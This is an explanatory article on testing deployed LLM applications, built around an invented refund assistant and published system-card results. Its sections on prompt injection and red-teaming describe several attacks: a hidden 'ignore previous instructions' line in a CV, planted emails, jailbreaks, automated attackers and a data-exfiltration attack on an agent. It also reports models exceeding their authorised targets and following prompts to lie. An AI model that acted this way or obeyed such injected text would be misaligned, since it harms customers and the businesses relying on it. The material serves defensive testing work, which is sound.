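# Continuous testing of deployed LLM applications: why a laboratory's tests do not cover a customer's configuration

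## What a deployed LLM application consists of and how software is tested in a pipeline

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text, predicts a likely next fragment, appends it and repeats. Companies rarely offer customers the model alone. They build an application around it, such as a support chat or a search assistant for internal documents, and keep changing that application after release. Continuous testing means running a stored set of tests, including attacks, against the whole application each time someone changes it, and using the results to decide whether the change goes live. The practice comes from ordinary software engineering, but it needs some adaptation because an LLM application can answer the same question in different ways.

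Two organisations usually share the work. The developer is the laboratory that trains the model; the deployer builds an application on it and offers that application to users or staff. The base model is the model as the developer supplies it, safety training included. (NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same words for an earlier stage, before the developer has trained the model to follow human preferences.)

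### What the deployer adds

The simplest addition is a system prompt, which consists of standing instructions that the application places before the user's messages. It describes the job in plain language, for example to answer questions about a customer's finances politely and briefly. Many deployers also add retrieval, often called RAG, in which a search component picks passages from a document store that fit the user's question and copies them into the model's input. NIST notes that this lets a deployer change the information available to the system without retraining the model.

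A tool is a function in the application's own code that the model can call to read data or change something. Permissions determine who may use which tool on which data, and where they are enforced matters a great deal. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a deliberately weak chatbot that a security consultant built with three tools, which fetched the weather, retrieved company documents and sent mail. Ordinary users were supposed to have access only to the weather tool. The application told the model this in a short text before each message, but no code enforced it. The chatbot revealed the mock contents of a contract file in response to a made-up story about starting a job in procurement.

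Deployers may also add filters, which are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. The model version, settings, system prompt, retrieval index, tools, permissions and filters make up the configuration, which is everything that determines the application's behaviour apart from what the user types. The configuration also determines how much harm a given failure does. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an application that can write to a database.

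### An invented example: the refund assistant

In this invented example, an online shop runs a refund assistant in its chat window. The shop rents a base model and writes a 40-line system prompt covering the tone of replies, the 30-day return period, the order in which to check a claim and the cases that go to a member of staff. An index holds the shop's policy documents and emails from customers. The model has one tool that looks up an order by its number and another that issues refunds. The refund tool's code rejects any single payment above €100, but no code checks whether the order belongs to the person in the chat or whether the shop has already refunded it. The shop relies on the system prompt for both checks, which is a design weakness that tests can detect.

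The assistant must never:

- pay a refund on an order to anyone but the customer who placed it;
- pay out more than €100 on one order, whether at once or in several payments;
- refund an order outside the return period, or refund the same purchase twice;
- disclose one customer's orders, address or emails to another;
- act on instructions that someone has planted in an email or a document;
- promise a refund, a price or a rule that the shop's policy does not contain.

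The last item has a precedent in *LLM red teaming*, a guide by the tool maker Promptfoo, which describes how a visitor talked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into selling a 2024 Tahoe for $1. The list is also incomplete, because an assistant that refused every request would comply with it. The shop also needs tests in which an honest customer with a valid claim gets the money.

### Prompt injection

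Prompt injection, a danger particular to language models, is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives through a document, a web page or the result of a tool call. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The refund assistant is vulnerable in the same way. Anyone can email the shop, the email goes into the index, and weeks later the search component may copy a sentence such as "this customer has approval for a full refund" into the model's input.

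Prompt injection is possible because the model receives the system prompt, retrieved email and customer message as one sequence of text, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers fixed with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from ever interpreting data as a command. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix, and advises deployers to use ordinary code to limit what the tools can do.

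Jailbreaking is a related term, and people often confuse the two. Natanzi and Tang use it for inducing a model to violate safety policies, for example by writing something harmful that its training should make it refuse. A refund fraudster doesn't need to do this, because the assistant is meant to pay refunds and the attack is to make it pay the wrong one.

### From a change to a release

Software teams have long used continuous integration to catch errors before they reach users. *Continuous Integration* (2024, first version 2001) describes a team in which everyone merges their changes into a shared codebase at least daily, and an automated build with tests checks every merge. IBM's *What is continuous integration?* explains that a server monitors the shared repository and, when it detects a change, builds the software and runs the tests.

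In the shop, an employee might rewrite one line of the system prompt and submit the new version to the repository (the change). The server then assembles a complete, runnable copy of the refund assistant from the files there (the build) and runs the stored tests against that copy (the test). A release gate, which is a rule about test results, blocks the change or lets it pass. If the change passes, the new version replaces the old one in the chat window (the release). The tests run automatically, mainly so that nobody has to remember to run them.

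In a conventional pipeline, a single failing test fails the build. *Continuous Integration* states the rule as "99.9% green is still red". It also sets a standard for test suites by imagining an imp that can alter the product's code but not its tests. A good suite would fail whatever damage the imp did.

### Why one expected output does not fit

A conventional test specifies an input and the one output that should follow. For example, a test might call the refund function with €101 and expect a rejection. Such tests remain fully useful in an LLM application because much of the application is still ordinary code. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into an outer shell of interfaces and tool code, a middle layer that composes the prompt, and the model itself. Established testing methods work directly on the shell but become less suitable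 closer to the model, where it is harder to compare expected with actual output.

Testing an LLM's output raises two problems that call for different remedies. First, many answers can be correct. "Your refund of €40 is on its way" and "We have sent €40 back to your card" should both pass, but a character-by-character comparison would fail one of them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness here as often "distributional rather than point-valued". Second, generation involves chance, so a test can pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system. When it fails, the team may be unable to tell whether the cause is a defect or chance.

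A gate that requires every test to pass can block most acceptable builds by chance. Suppose the shop has 200 tests, and an acceptable version of the assistant passes each of them 99% of the time. If the runs are independent, all 200 pass in only about 13% of builds (0.99 to the power of 200). A team with that gate would either stop releasing or start ignoring failures.

Tests can partly handle the variety of right answers by checking what happened instead of how the reply is worded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the model developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the database after the run. An assistant can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. The guide sketches a test for a refund agent similar to the invented one: the agent must have called a tool that verifies identity, the refund must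 be at most 100, and the records must show the refund as processed. Plain code can check all three conditions, however the reply is phrased.

Anthropic, however, warns against prescribing an exact sequence of tool calls, since agents (applications in which the model works through several steps with tools) often find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. Huo and colleagues lean towards checking the steps, because many failures are visible only there. This disagreement mostly doesn't matter for the prohibitions on the shop's list, since a payment to the wrong person is a failure whatever steps led to it, even if the agent's final reply is a courteous refusal. But a false promise does not appear in the payment records, so a person or a program has to read the reply.

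### Four activities that share the name of testing

Benchmarking a model means running a fixed set of questions through it and scoring the answers by a fixed method, which makes it easy to compare models. The questions usually go to the base model without any deployer's system prompt or tools, and they cover harms that their writers had already defined. For this reason, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a report from Microsoft's red team, argues that red teaming is a separate activity that takes more human effort and is more likely to find something new.

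Red-teaming by people came from military war games by way of cybersecurity. Testers act as attackers, or sometimes as ordinary users in difficulty, and look for ways to make the system fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which testers injected prompts in a little-used language, which exposed the names of internal functions. The testers then used an indirect injection to generate a script that ran those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. A prewritten list of questions would not have included this attack. Red-teaming does not always require this much skill. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), published by IMDA, the Singapore government agency that ran the event, reports that simple prompting techniques could be effective when over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to make applications leak data.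 But human testers are slow and expensive, and a shop cannot assemble a red team each time an employee edits a line.

Automated red-team tests use software for the repetitive work. In the usual arrangement, as NVISO describes it, one model writes attacks suited to the application, the target responds, and another model grades the response. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, a commercial service, starts from prepared attack goals and can disguise them, for instance by reversing the characters of a request that the model would refuse in plain spelling. A program can repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work, which a person could not do by hand in an afternoon. However, Microsoft lists its test for prohibited actions as English-only and limited to a single turn of conversation, and recommends that people review the results for false alarms. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*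 (2025) objects to this use of the term, arguing that red teaming is an exercise in critical thinking that goes beyond technical testing, manual or automated. The objection is reasonable, and "red-team test" is best understood simply as a test that tries to make the system do something it must not do.

A regression test is a stored test that the team runs again after a change, to see whether something that worked has broken. It need not involve an attacker, and a request from an honest customer with a valid claim makes a good one. Anthropic expects a regression suite to pass at nearly 100%, unlike capability tests, which start with a low pass rate because they measure what the system cannot yet do reliably. Regression tests for an LLM application also have to tolerate harmless variation. Ma and colleagues suggest testing whether the model behaves consistently across paraphrases. Their example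 for code generation is a set of 100 descriptions of the same function, where the model should produce functionally correct code for at least 95%.

The categories overlap in practice, which is useful. Suppose a human tester discovers that the refund assistant will pay €90 twice on one order if the customer complains of a failed transfer. The shop fixes the fault, stores the conversation, and runs it as an automated regression test on every later build.

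### Attack success rate

The main result of a red-team test is commonly the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successful. The judge is the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether an output is a failure. The attack success rate is older than chatbots, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* still describes it in terms of attacks that make a model misclassify its input. Success is easy to establish for those attacks because the correct label is known, but it is harder to decide whether a reply discloses too much about another customer.

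Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a notation that shows what goes into the number. Let L be the system, φ its configuration and P an attack prompt. The system's response is L(P; φ). The judge J assigns 1 to the response if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. Over n attempts,

attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ; φ); Pᵢ).

Each symbol represents a choice that can change the result, and the choice of judge alone can change it substantially. In NVISO's trial, the grading model passed 93.33% of the test cases, but the author read the responses and found one successful attack that it had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. Those percentages fit a run of 15 cases, in which case one misjudged response had halved the measured attack success rate from about 13% to about 7%.

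For a chatbot, φ may be little more than a system prompt and a few settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. For the refund assistant, φ must also include the index and the two tools. A developer that measures the base model before release has none of these in its φ, so its figure cannot simply replace the shop's own.

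## What a laboratory's pre-release tests establish, and where the inference to a customer's system fails

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the tests it ran beforehand. In addition to tests of the bare chatbot, the cards of late 2026 include tests of agents with tools, tests with simulated attackers and some tests of the developer's own products with their system prompts and safeguards. Before relying on a number from a card, a deployer has to find out which configuration produced it.

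### What the system cards cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, everyday harmful requests, political bias, misuse of agents, prompt injection and misaligned behaviour such as deception. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, the version for vetted organisations, has looser ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their November successors.

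OpenAI's tests cover a similar range. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has chapters on jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, hallucinations, obedience to restrictions and deception, plus results from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has long chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

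Anthropic tests how the model handles everyday harmful requests by sending it single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and by having another model play a user who steers a longer conversation towards harm. It runs these tests through the API, the interface through which deployers rent the model, with no system prompt. It also runs them on claude.ai, its own chat product, with a nearly final version of that product's system prompt. Neither configuration includes the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

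| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: harmless replies | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single benign requests: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child-safety conversations: appropriate throughout | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Election conversations: appropriate throughout | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The claude.ai system prompt cut the failure rate on single harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, but led to a few refusals of harmless ones. It made no measurable difference in conversations about elections. Neither the results with this prompt nor those without it cover a deployer's application, because the deployer writes its own system prompt.

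Some of these failures would not be failures in every application. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose for a drug and then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading penalises such procedural detail, but a harm-reduction charity might want that answer. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a testing framework from Singapore's government technology agency, describes the opposite case, in which the owner of a refund chatbot may want it to decline any conversation about self-harm, even where a general safety classifier would rate its reply as safe and empathetic.

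The card's advice to customers is brief and covers only what to add to an application. After the child-safety results, Anthropic writes, "we encourage API developers to apply system prompt safeguards". Its usage policy also requires enterprise customers who serve minors to adopt further safeguards. For advice on how to test the resulting application, customers have to turn to the company's separate guide to agent evaluations, which includes a sketch of a test for a refund agent.

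Both developers also test whether agents take harmful or unauthorised actions. Anthropic gave its coding agent, with the usual tools and system prompt, 61 malicious requests ten times each, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. It also refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

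### Agents under prompt injection

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, set the pattern for testing agents against injected instructions. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office suite, chat workspace, bank and travel service. In 629 attack cases, it hides an attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return. Code then checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent completed its task and whether it carried out the attack.

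Newer benchmarks use much more human effort. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack current models. It has worked with the British and American government institutes for AI testing and several developers to turn the results into the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and in 1.0% with 15 attempts. Among the other developers' models in the comparison, the lowest success rate with 15 attempts was 9.2%.

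Anthropic points out that a model can do well against a fixed collection of known attacks and remain open to new ones. The company therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade against older Claude models on the same scenarios used in the test, then gives it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new model. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1, with and without safeguards specific to prompt injection, such as probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it.

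| Setting | Attacks | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, same scenarios | stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios | Shade | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |

The stronger version of Shade succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 coding scenarios, and in 36 of them with the safeguards on. Anthropic treats this as a stress test because real attackers seldom know the target deployment in advance, and each attempt could expose them. That is fair, but anyone can open a chat with the refund assistant and learn how it behaves.

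OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The failure rates were therefore 0.01% and 2.87%. The refund assistant is exposed to indirect injections, the type with the higher failure rate, because it reads strangers' emails. OpenAI's percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies used different attacks and scenarios.

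The measured attack success rate can change even for one model on one benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that when Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark succeeded in 2.0% of cases. In September Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. It had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reporting, and the new runs included a safeguard that hands some requests to an older model. Results may also depend on which benchmark is used. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach*, which tests long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with what happened when Gray Swan strengthened Shade.

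### The argument, premise by premise

The case against carrying such results over to a customer's system has five premises:

1. A test result supports claims about the configuration that the testers ran.
2. An application's behaviour depends on its configuration.
3. Customers' configurations are private, and there are too many for a developer to test.
4. Some failures cannot occur until the deployer attaches its own data and tools.
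5. Configurations change after release.

A developer's results therefore cannot establish that a particular customer's application is safe enough to release. Someone with access to that application has to test it, and test it again after it changes.

Anyone who applies a test result to a second configuration has to assume that the two differ only in ways that don't affect the outcome. Engineers routinely make such assumptions, often rightly. For example, nobody retests a lift because the building's owner has repainted it. If system prompts and tools had as little effect on the outcome, the argument for retesting a customer's configuration would fail.

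A customer's configuration can change how a model behaves. The claude.ai system prompt changed the same model's failure rate on harmful requests eleven-fold. An instruction can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 follows system prompts that call for knowingly false statements more often than its recent predecessors did, when it rates the harm as low. If a shop tells its assistant to call every item "almost sold out", the assistant might do so. Goh and colleagues tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic adversarial prompts and 33,600 disguised variants, and attributed the notable differences between the chatbots' responses to configuration and context. They also cite experiments in which retrieval, or a small change to a system prompt, made a model less safe.

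Suppose that deployers choose only whether to include each of ten system-prompt rules, ten tools and five filters. Those 25 yes-or-no choices allow 2 to the power of 25, or 33,554,432, configurations. At one minute each, testing them all would take a developer about 64 years. Counting differences in the wording of the rules or the contents of the document index would make the number far larger. Goh and colleagues suspect that the number of possible configurations is why HarmBench, a well-known benchmark of harmful requests, leaves filters out of its tests even though its creators recognise that filters are important.

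However, a developer could in principle test a random sample of its customers' applications, even if there are too many to test them all, just as a pollster can learn a lot about 33 million voters from a thousand of them. But the sample would give only an average. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every application fails one time in a hundred, or that one application in a hundred fails every time and the others never do. The shop needs to know how often its own application fails, which it cannot work out from the average.

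Privacy is the bigger obstacle, because it prevents the developer from drawing a proper sample. When an application calls the model, the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved passages pass through the developer's servers. But the refund tool's code stays with the shop, and that code determines whether anything checks who owns an order. OpenAI comes nearest to sampling real use in its GPT-6 Astra card, which describes forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

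Some failures require the deployer's data, because a model cannot reveal a customer's address that is neither in its training data nor in its input. Promptfoo lists leaks from retrieved documents, unauthorised access through tools, and indirect prompt injection among the failures that appear only once a model is part of a larger application. Indirect prompt injection does not quite belong on that list, since developers test for it by attaching their own tools and mock data. A developer can measure how readily a model reveals an invented address, but cannot find out whether the shop's search component would pass the model a real one.

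Often the fault lies in another part of the system, not the model. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) points out that a search component without access control may retrieve documents that the user has no right to see. If the model then answers accurately from those documents, it has worked correctly, and no score for the model measures the leak.

An attack on Anthropic's Cowork agent, which VentureBeat reported early in 2026, depended on both the model and the application around it. Researchers at PromptArmor hid instructions in a file in the user's folder, and the agent sent private data out through a web address on the application's list of permitted destinations. The attack worked with both a small Claude model and the most capable one at the time. A stricter list would have blocked that route for any model.

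Configurations change after release. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two sister models, on 7 October, and released GPT-6.2 in mid-November. Smaller changes are easier to miss. Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier runs on Claude 5 models, which it had labelled "without thinking", had used step-by-step reasoning because a new API default switched it on wherever the tester did not set it explicitly. A shop could make the same mistake, since even a specialist testing company did.

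### How far wider tests and better models close the gap

Some laboratory tests already cover several configurations. Anthropic ran its browser attacks inside Cowork, a product that people use, and its alignment tests used a variety of system prompts and agent software. This makes the results more informative for a customer with a similar application, but they vary greatly among the applications tested, which limits how far they extend to a new one. On the IPI benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had no success against Fable 5.1 in the tool-use scenarios and succeeded in 4.1% of cases where the model operated a computer through its screen. The first version of Shade broke 31 coding scenarios and failed on nine. A customer has little basis for predicting which of these results its own application would resemble.

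Test results also depend on which attacks were used. Anthropic excludes models that were targets in the competitions from its IPI comparison, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models and the attacks work better on them. Attacks tailored to an application would likewise work better on that application. A fraudster would tailor an attack to the refund assistant's 30-day rule, which nobody at a laboratory has done.

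A more robust model probably lowers risk on average, so customers benefit from laboratory work even if they don't test, and they have good reason to read system cards before choosing a model. But it does not necessarily lower the risk in every deployment, because a model that is more robust in one setting can be less robust in another. With injection safeguards off, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.07% of attempts when it operated a computer, compared with 2.25% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the browser the order was reversed, with 2.64% for Fable 5.1 and 0.28% for Sonnet 5.

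A shop also needs more than resistance to injection. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. That may matter more than any injection score for an assistant that relies on its system prompt to establish who owns an order. A deployer can also offset the gain in injection resistance by trusting the new model with more, for example by raising the refund limit.

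A deployer's filters can make an application safer than the model inside it, so a poor laboratory result may not carry over to the application either. In the browser tests, Anthropic's strongest safeguards reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 29 to none. Goh and colleagues add that measures outside the model, such as requiring users to log in, can make an application with a poor test score acceptable. Because the system around the model can lower the risk as well as raise it, the laboratory's figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the customer's risk.

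Safeguards can also interfere with one another. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects possible cyberattack work, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger Shade, about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 were passed on this way. Every successful attack came from an Opus 4.8 response, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups of requests differed, so this does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, and on the IPI benchmark the handover made no noticeable difference. Still, a safeguard against one danger may have increased exposure to another, and Anthropic found this only by testing the parts together.

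A laboratory result is a sensible reason to prefer one model to another and gives a rough first estimate of how an application will behave. It also helps a deployer decide what to test. For example, if a shop's model resists injected text but accepts unverified claims, the shop should write more tests in which customers lie. The result does not give the shop a failure rate for its own assistant, and the model's developer could not measure that rate without the shop's prompt, index and tools.

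### What only the developer can test

Customers have to rely on the laboratory for tests of hazardous knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers need versions without the usual safeguards, experts who can judge the answers, and permission to ask the questions. For some of its tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards and are not available to customers.

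SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what testers can learn from access to a model without all its safeguards. OpenAI gave SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, several variants of the unreleased model, including one with the external biological classifiers off and one with no biological safeguards. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request on the task. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a customer testing the finished product would have seen refusals both before and after the repair.

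Even with access to such versions, someone has to interpret the results to judge how dangerous a model is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November card, cites an exercise using a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have crossed it. A refund shop cannot resolve that dispute and should not have to.

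Goh and colleagues worry that their framework "may inadvertently shift the burden of evaluation away from frontier model developers", and insist that application tests should complement developers' tests, not replace them. The way developers already repair weaknesses gives this worry some basis. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement on child safety. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with both problems. In July Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with that prompt than without it. The prompt protects people who use claude.ai, but a company that uses the same model through the API gets the benefit only if it writes comparable instructions and checks that they work.

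This practice is defensible because changing a system prompt is faster than retraining a model, and some customers have legitimate uses for a model with fewer restrictions. But every customer starts with any weakness that appears without a system prompt, and a small deployer is unlikely to employ anyone who knows how grooming works. Whatever the law requires of each party, the developer is better placed to fix such a weakness. Anthropic said in June that it was working on these problems in training. In September, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in all of the child-safety conversations on claude.ai and in 84% of those without a system prompt.

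## How system prompts, retrieval and tools change what a model does

Researchers have measured the effects of system prompts and retrieval by changing only the component being studied and keeping the model and the user's request the same. The evidence on tools comes mostly from large attack competitions, which show how agents fail but don't test the same model without its tools for comparison. Much of this research uses small open models, many now several generations old, because anyone can run them without a developer's filters.

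### System prompts

Even a system prompt unrelated to safety can change how well a model resists attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three established attack methods to prepare jailbreaks against seven open models in their default configuration. They then replayed the same text under five system prompts, each of which gave the model a personality trait such as conscientiousness or extraversion. They set the temperature to 0 so that random word choice would not affect the comparison.

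With the conscientious personality, one attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. Another attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak failed under every system prompt, so a test of plain harmful questions would have missed these differences.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful, which is about what chance would produce. If the default were one of six interchangeable configurations, at least one other would beat it five times out of six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the changes and the difficulty of predicting them are better evidence. The conscientious personality that added 56 percentage points under one attack added 4 under another and none under the third. Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts that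 users had shared, which changed the default success rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 points.

Llama-2 dates from 2023. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with eight kinds of safety instruction at three levels of detail. They wanted to know whether such instructions make a model better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, or just readier to refuse. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

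d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it is more likely to refuse requests of either kind.

Average c was 0.302 with instructions that stressed refusing and 0.553 with instructions that stressed answering, and it was lower with the former in all 13 models. Average d′ hardly changed. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, a typical value in the study, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse without significantly improving d′.

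Differences in d′ came mainly from the choice of model. However, the evidence is weakest for the newest models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each, and a human rater agreed with the automatic labels on 72 of 105 responses from those models.

These effects are much smaller than the largest ones Park and colleagues found, possibly because the requests were plain. An optimised attack may bring a model close to the point where it stops refusing, and a small change can then determine whether it refuses or complies. Park and colleagues offer some support for this, as they identified a direction in the models' internal activity related to refusal, and a model's position along it strongly predicted whether a jailbreak worked.

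The distance between a system prompt and an attack also affects how well the prompt protects the model. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes an experiment in which passages from old books were inserted between a protective system prompt and a jailbreak. The prompt worked well when the inserted text was short but less well as it grew, and at some lengths the model did worse than with the same text and no system prompt. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that the position of a harmful request within a long input can determine whether a jailbreak succeeds, and suggests placing the user's question at the end. The refund assistant may have a long email thread between its 40 lines of instructions and the customer's message, so testing it only with short chats could overstate its safety.

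System prompts can also make a model safer. A prompt in *PsychoSafe* (2026) reduced average compliance with disguised harmful requests from 25.4% to 19.0% without retraining. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested an instruction to consider the combined harm of information scattered through a long text. The instruction made all three tested models safer, but its effect on their responses to harmless requests varied by model.

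### Rules that only the deployer has

Most of these experiments concern content that almost any developer would want its model to refuse. A deployer also has rules specific to its application, which no model could learn in training. In *Security Steerability is All You Need*, Hazan, Habler and colleagues (2025) use the term "security steerability" for a model's ability to follow such rules under attack. They tested 14 small open models in two ways. One test gives the model a harmless but firm restriction, for example that a weather assistant must not give travel advice, and then has a user try to get round it with odd spellings or common jailbreaks. The other tells the model to reverse any text it receives, then sends it a question, which the model may answer instead of reversing.

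Hazan and colleagues compared the results with the same models' resistance to ordinary jailbreaks. The correlations were 0.1 for the first test and −0.03 for the second. Gemma 2 9B was rather weak against ordinary jailbreaks but followed the deployer's rules well, while the smallest Llama 3.2 model showed the opposite pattern.

Fourteen models are too few to establish that the two abilities are unrelated. An approximate 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.1 runs from −0.45 to 0.60, so the relationship could be fairly strong. The reversal test also partly measures skill, since small models struggle to reverse text even when nobody is attacking them, and none scored above about 67%. Still, those two models show that a good jailbreak score does not guarantee that a model will follow a shop's 30-day rule. The models tested are small and superseded, so the correlation may differ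 for the large commercial models that most deployers rent.

### Retrieval

Companies often add retrieval to make answers more reliable, but it can also make a model less safe. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models with and without retrieval. For retrieval, a search program added the five best-matching paragraphs of English Wikipedia to the prompt, with an instruction to use only those. The rate of unsafe answers rose sharply in eight of the 11 models. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the model became vulnerable in all 16 categories of harm instead of seven.

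Unsafe paragraphs explain only a small part of the increase in unsafe answers. In 94.7% of cases, the automatic judges classified none of the five paragraphs as unsafe. In those cases, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. GPT-4o did so 11.4% of the time, up from 3.6% without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training does not carry over well when the model is asked to summarise sources. Relevant documents may make the topic seem acceptable, and once the model starts to answer,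 it may then draw on everything it learned in training to be helpful.

The experiment does not establish that mechanism. The instructions changed along with the documents, so some of the effect may come from the wording of the prompt. Some of the "harmless" paragraphs may also have contained part of an answer, because a paragraph counted as unsafe only if two judges agreed.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these possibilities by choosing the documents themselves. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, which is related to, but not the same as, the percentage of unsafe answers.

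| Model | No documents | One document has the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
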